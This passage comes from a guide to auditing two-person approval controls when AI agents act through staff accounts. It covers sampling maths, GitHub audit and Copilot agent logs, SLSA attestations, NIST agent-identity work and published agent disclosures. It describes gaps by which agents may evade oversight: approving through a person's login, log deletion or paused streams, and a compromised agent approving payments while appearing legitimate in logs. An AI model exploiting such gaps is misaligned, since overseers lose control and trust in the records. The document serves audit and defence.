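Identifying the person behind each account is likely to be the hardest step. A staff directory links Ben's account to Ben, but it doesn't show whether he or an agent clicked "approve". Saved session transcripts can show which, as they did for some approvals at Bashi AI. An auditor should ask for them early, before anyone deletes them, and report the approvals that remain unclear as a separate group. If 12 of 300 approvals are unclear, the share of the sample without a human approval could be from 0% to 4%, even if people gave the other 288.

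The settings history has to cover the whole period and include even the briefest changes, like the ten-second one at Bashi AI. It should also include software updates that changed a default. If the company began letting Copilot approve pull requests on 1 October, the auditor should test the months before and after that date separately.

An auditor can use test actions to check whether the software waits for a second person. Ana's agent could open a pull request that adds a blank line, and Ana could try to approve and merge it. If GitHub stops her, the auditor should also try other routes, such as connecting directly to the ordering system or having one administrator change the approval rule.

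These tests have to run on the live system, because a test copy may have different settings. They also have to be large enough to trigger the control. At the fictional company where a manager must approve orders above $10,000, a $50 test order would go through whether or not the control worked. A $10,001 order placed with a supplier who has agreed to cancel it would be a better test. Someone senior should authorise each test in writing without warning the approvers. AS 2201 also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

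### How many actions to sample

Suppose a share *p* of all actions lack a required approval. If the auditor picks *n* actions at random, the chance that none of them lacks an approval is about

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 1% of the company's actions lacked an approval, the chance of finding no missing approvals in a sample of *n* = 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance would be even lower if *p* were higher. An auditor who finds no missing approvals among 300 actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

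If a sample of *n* actions contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. That is about 5% for a sample of 60, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions. If one action in a sample of 300 lacks an approval, the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor should also find out how that action got through, because anybody may be able to use the same route again.

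This arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list and can recognise a missing approval. If the company picks the 300 actions, a clean result means little. The same is true if the auditor accepts any approval from another account, because every merge at Bashi AI would have passed that test.

Rare, severe actions need a separate sample. In the previous section's invented example, 10,000 actions in a month included 100 severe ones, ten of which had no human approval. A random sample of 300 actions would contain about three severe ones on average, and would have about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of missing all ten unapproved ones. An upper limit of 1% doesn't help either, because 1% of 10,000 actions is 100, which is the total number of severe actions.

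The auditor can check all 100 severe actions. If the auditor checked a random half and found nothing wrong, up to four of the 100 could still be unapproved at 95% confidence, which is too many if each could delete a database. AS 2201 likewise requires more evidence for higher-risk controls.

If software enforces the rule, a complete settings history and a few well-chosen tests may be more informative than a larger sample of merges, because even 300 properly approved merges do not rule out a way for Ben to merge alone.

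### GitHub's review and audit logs

An auditor checking merges on GitHub needs two kinds of record. One is the review record, which, according to GitHub's developer documentation, contains the reviewer's account, the account type, the verdict, the time and the identifier of the version reviewed. An approval covers the final code if that identifier matches the last version in the pull request.

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists audit log entries for submitting, dismissing and deleting a review, for changing the required number of approvals, and for an administrator overriding the rule. It lists no field in the review entries for the verdict or the version reviewed, so an outsider cannot confirm from the log alone that Ben approved the final code.

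Both records identify an account rather than a person. The log entry for a submitted review has a field that marks AI agents, and other fields describe the access token and the software that sent the request. These fields may help an auditor spot scripted approvals. But people also approve changes with command-line tools, and an agent working through Ben's login may leave much the same traces as Ben.

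GitHub writes and stores the log for customers who use its own site, so the audited company would presumably find it hard to alter an entry. The greater risk is that entries disappear before the audit. GitHub keeps most events for 180 days and Git events, which include pushes of code, for seven days, according to its *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account*. An auditor who arrives at the end of the year without earlier arrangements would find about half the year missing.

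Large customers can keep a longer record by sending copies elsewhere, but they control those copies. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, enterprise owners choose the destination and can pause or delete the stream at any time. GitHub holds a week of events during a pause, but if the pause lasts three weeks, the stream resumes from the present. GitHub is also previewing streaming to several destinations at once, so one copy could go to storage that the auditor controls. Some events may arrive twice, so the auditor has to remove duplicates before counting approvals.

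Companies that run GitHub on their own servers have more control over the original log. According to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*, they can choose how long to keep the data, and the server permanently deletes anything older. An auditor should ask when the company last changed the retention period and, ideally, arrange for an outside copy of the log before the audit period begins.

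### Copilot's agent log

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes log entries for GitHub's own agent. They mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the agent's session if there was one, and name the user who initiated the action. An auditor can compare that user with the person who approved the pull request. If they are the same person, only one person took part.

Tenki, which sells a code-review tool, says the agent's commits also link to the session's logs, which show the files the agent read and the tests it ran. An auditor can therefore trace a change on the live system back to the request that led to it.

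GitHub's audit log leaves out the prompts users send to Copilot from their own computers, according to *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a guide from the security firm Cantina. GitHub is previewing a stream of Copilot requests and responses for some enterprise customers, which would fill part of this gap. Neither the log nor the stream would cover another company's agent working through Ana's login.

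Copilot's log still identifies Ana by her account, which someone else might have been using. The log has the same 180-day limit as the main audit log, and the same weakness once the company controls the only copy.

### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was made. In-toto is an open format for such statements, and SLSA (2023) gives an example that records a human review of a particular commit. Editing the statement later invalidates the signature, and changing the code gives it a new identifier that the statement does not cover.

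A valid signature can be attached to a false statement. If an agent approves a change through Ben's account, the platform could sign a statement that Ben reviewed it. SLSA requires human reviewers but leaves each platform to document how it identifies people. The attestation therefore proves only that an account the platform treats as human gave the approval.

It also matters who signs the attestations. Under SLSA, the platform that hosts the code issues them, which is reassuring if an outside company runs the platform, but a company that hosts its own code may be signing statements about itself. SLSA also lets organisations remove code and its history for legal or privacy reasons, and the log of removals may be private. SLSA recommends that a removal require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, which would be a useful two-person control over the evidence.

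Anyone with access to a version of the code must also be able to get its attestations, so a customer could check them without relying on the company's auditor. But SLSA lets each platform choose the format of the detailed record, so a tool that reads one platform's records may not read another's. The summary has a standard format, but its list of levels stops at Level 3, and two-party review begins at Level 4. This looks like an oversight. A platform can add the missing information as an extra property.

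In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) reviewed ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents and their tool calls) and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### Standards for agent identity

The US standards agency NIST has started work on part of this problem but has not set a standard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve its actions. They also asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. An auditor would need answers to all three questions.

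The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a November conference talk. NIST still describes the demonstration project as planned. It has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page by the NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible. The initial work covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so it may not help a broker whose customers bring their own agents.

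NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving agents their own identities and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. When people lend agents their logins or run them under local user accounts, it is hard to tell who did what. The post points to existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person delegate limited access without sharing a password, and to newer ones that would pass the details of an authorisation from one agent to the next.

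Separate identities would make the audit much easier if software also recorded who instructed each agent, but they would not reveal every misuse. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in guidance that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech.

| Record | Does it show a person or an account? | Could the audited company alter it? |
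|---|---|---|
| GitHub review record | An account, with the exact version reviewed | Staff can dismiss or delete a review, but the audit log records this |
| GitHub audit log | An account; some entries mark AI agents | Hard on GitHub's own site; on its own server, the company sets when entries are deleted |
| Streamed copy of the log | The same accounts | Yes, unless somebody else controls the storage |
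| Copilot's agent log | The agent's session and the account that started it | As for the audit log |
| SLSA and in-toto attestations | An account that the platform treats as a person | Not without breaking the signature, unless the company also controls the signing |
| NIST's work on agent identity | No record yet | Does not apply |

### What developers disclose

Outsiders without access to a company's systems have to rely on what developers publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and could document such testing for only three.

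According to the index, three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

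These findings cover whether a user must confirm an action, not how many different people must approve it. Vendors often could not supply that number because each customer chooses its own approval rules. But they could publish the default number of approvals for each type of action, who can change it, and whether the requester's own approval counts. GitHub already publishes much of this for Copilot.

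Public information also goes out of date quickly. Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety categories, and eight months later Anthropic changed the agent's default so that most commands no longer need a person's approval. The index did not test the agents. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers provided substantive comments.

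### Could evaluators inside AI companies check approvals?

An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company could carry out the seven steps, but only with the right access. Testing a model before its release, for example, does not show who approved the code that trained it. To check approvals, the evaluator would need the code host's logs, the settings history, the agents' session records and a way to match accounts to staff. Permission to run test actions would matter most, because the evaluator could then check for routes that the company had not mentioned.

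Evaluators must also be able to report what they find. A company may have good reason to remove the name of a secret project or the details of an unfixed security flaw. It could still let the evaluator publish how many actions were sampled, how many lacked an approval, how many were unclear, and whether one person could get round the rule. If the company can remove those results too, readers cannot tell whether the audit found no problems or the company removed them from the report.

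### Objections to an audit

If tracing one action takes ten minutes, a sample of 300 takes 50 hours. Checking another 100 severe actions at half an hour each brings the total to 100 hours, which is a lot for a small firm. Software can reduce the work by comparing accounts and version identifiers for every merge, so that the auditor investigates only the doubtful cases and the severe actions. A company with few staff could also skip the large sample and check only its severe actions and its settings. For a large company whose agents can make payments or delete databases, 100 hours of an auditor's time does not seem excessive.

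Staff privacy is a harder problem. The records show when each person worked, whose requests they approved and how quickly. Some also include their prompts to an AI assistant. Managers could use this to rank staff by speed, which would encourage careless approvals. An auditor could work mostly with code names, since the main check is whether the requester and the approvers are different people. Someone would still have to match the code names to real staff, but they could do this only for the sampled actions and keep the results from managers. Most checks would not require reading anyone's prompts.

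The most serious objection is that an audit may produce approvals without scrutiny. If a company has promised two approvals for each severe action, the easiest way to keep that promise is to have two people click a button without reviewing the action, and the company's records would still show full compliance.

An auditor can make this kind of staging harder to keep up by measuring review times and planting harmless faults, as the previous section described, and by asking reviewers to explain changes they approved the day before. A staged approval still requires a second person to take part, but a company should not present it as evidence that someone examined the action.
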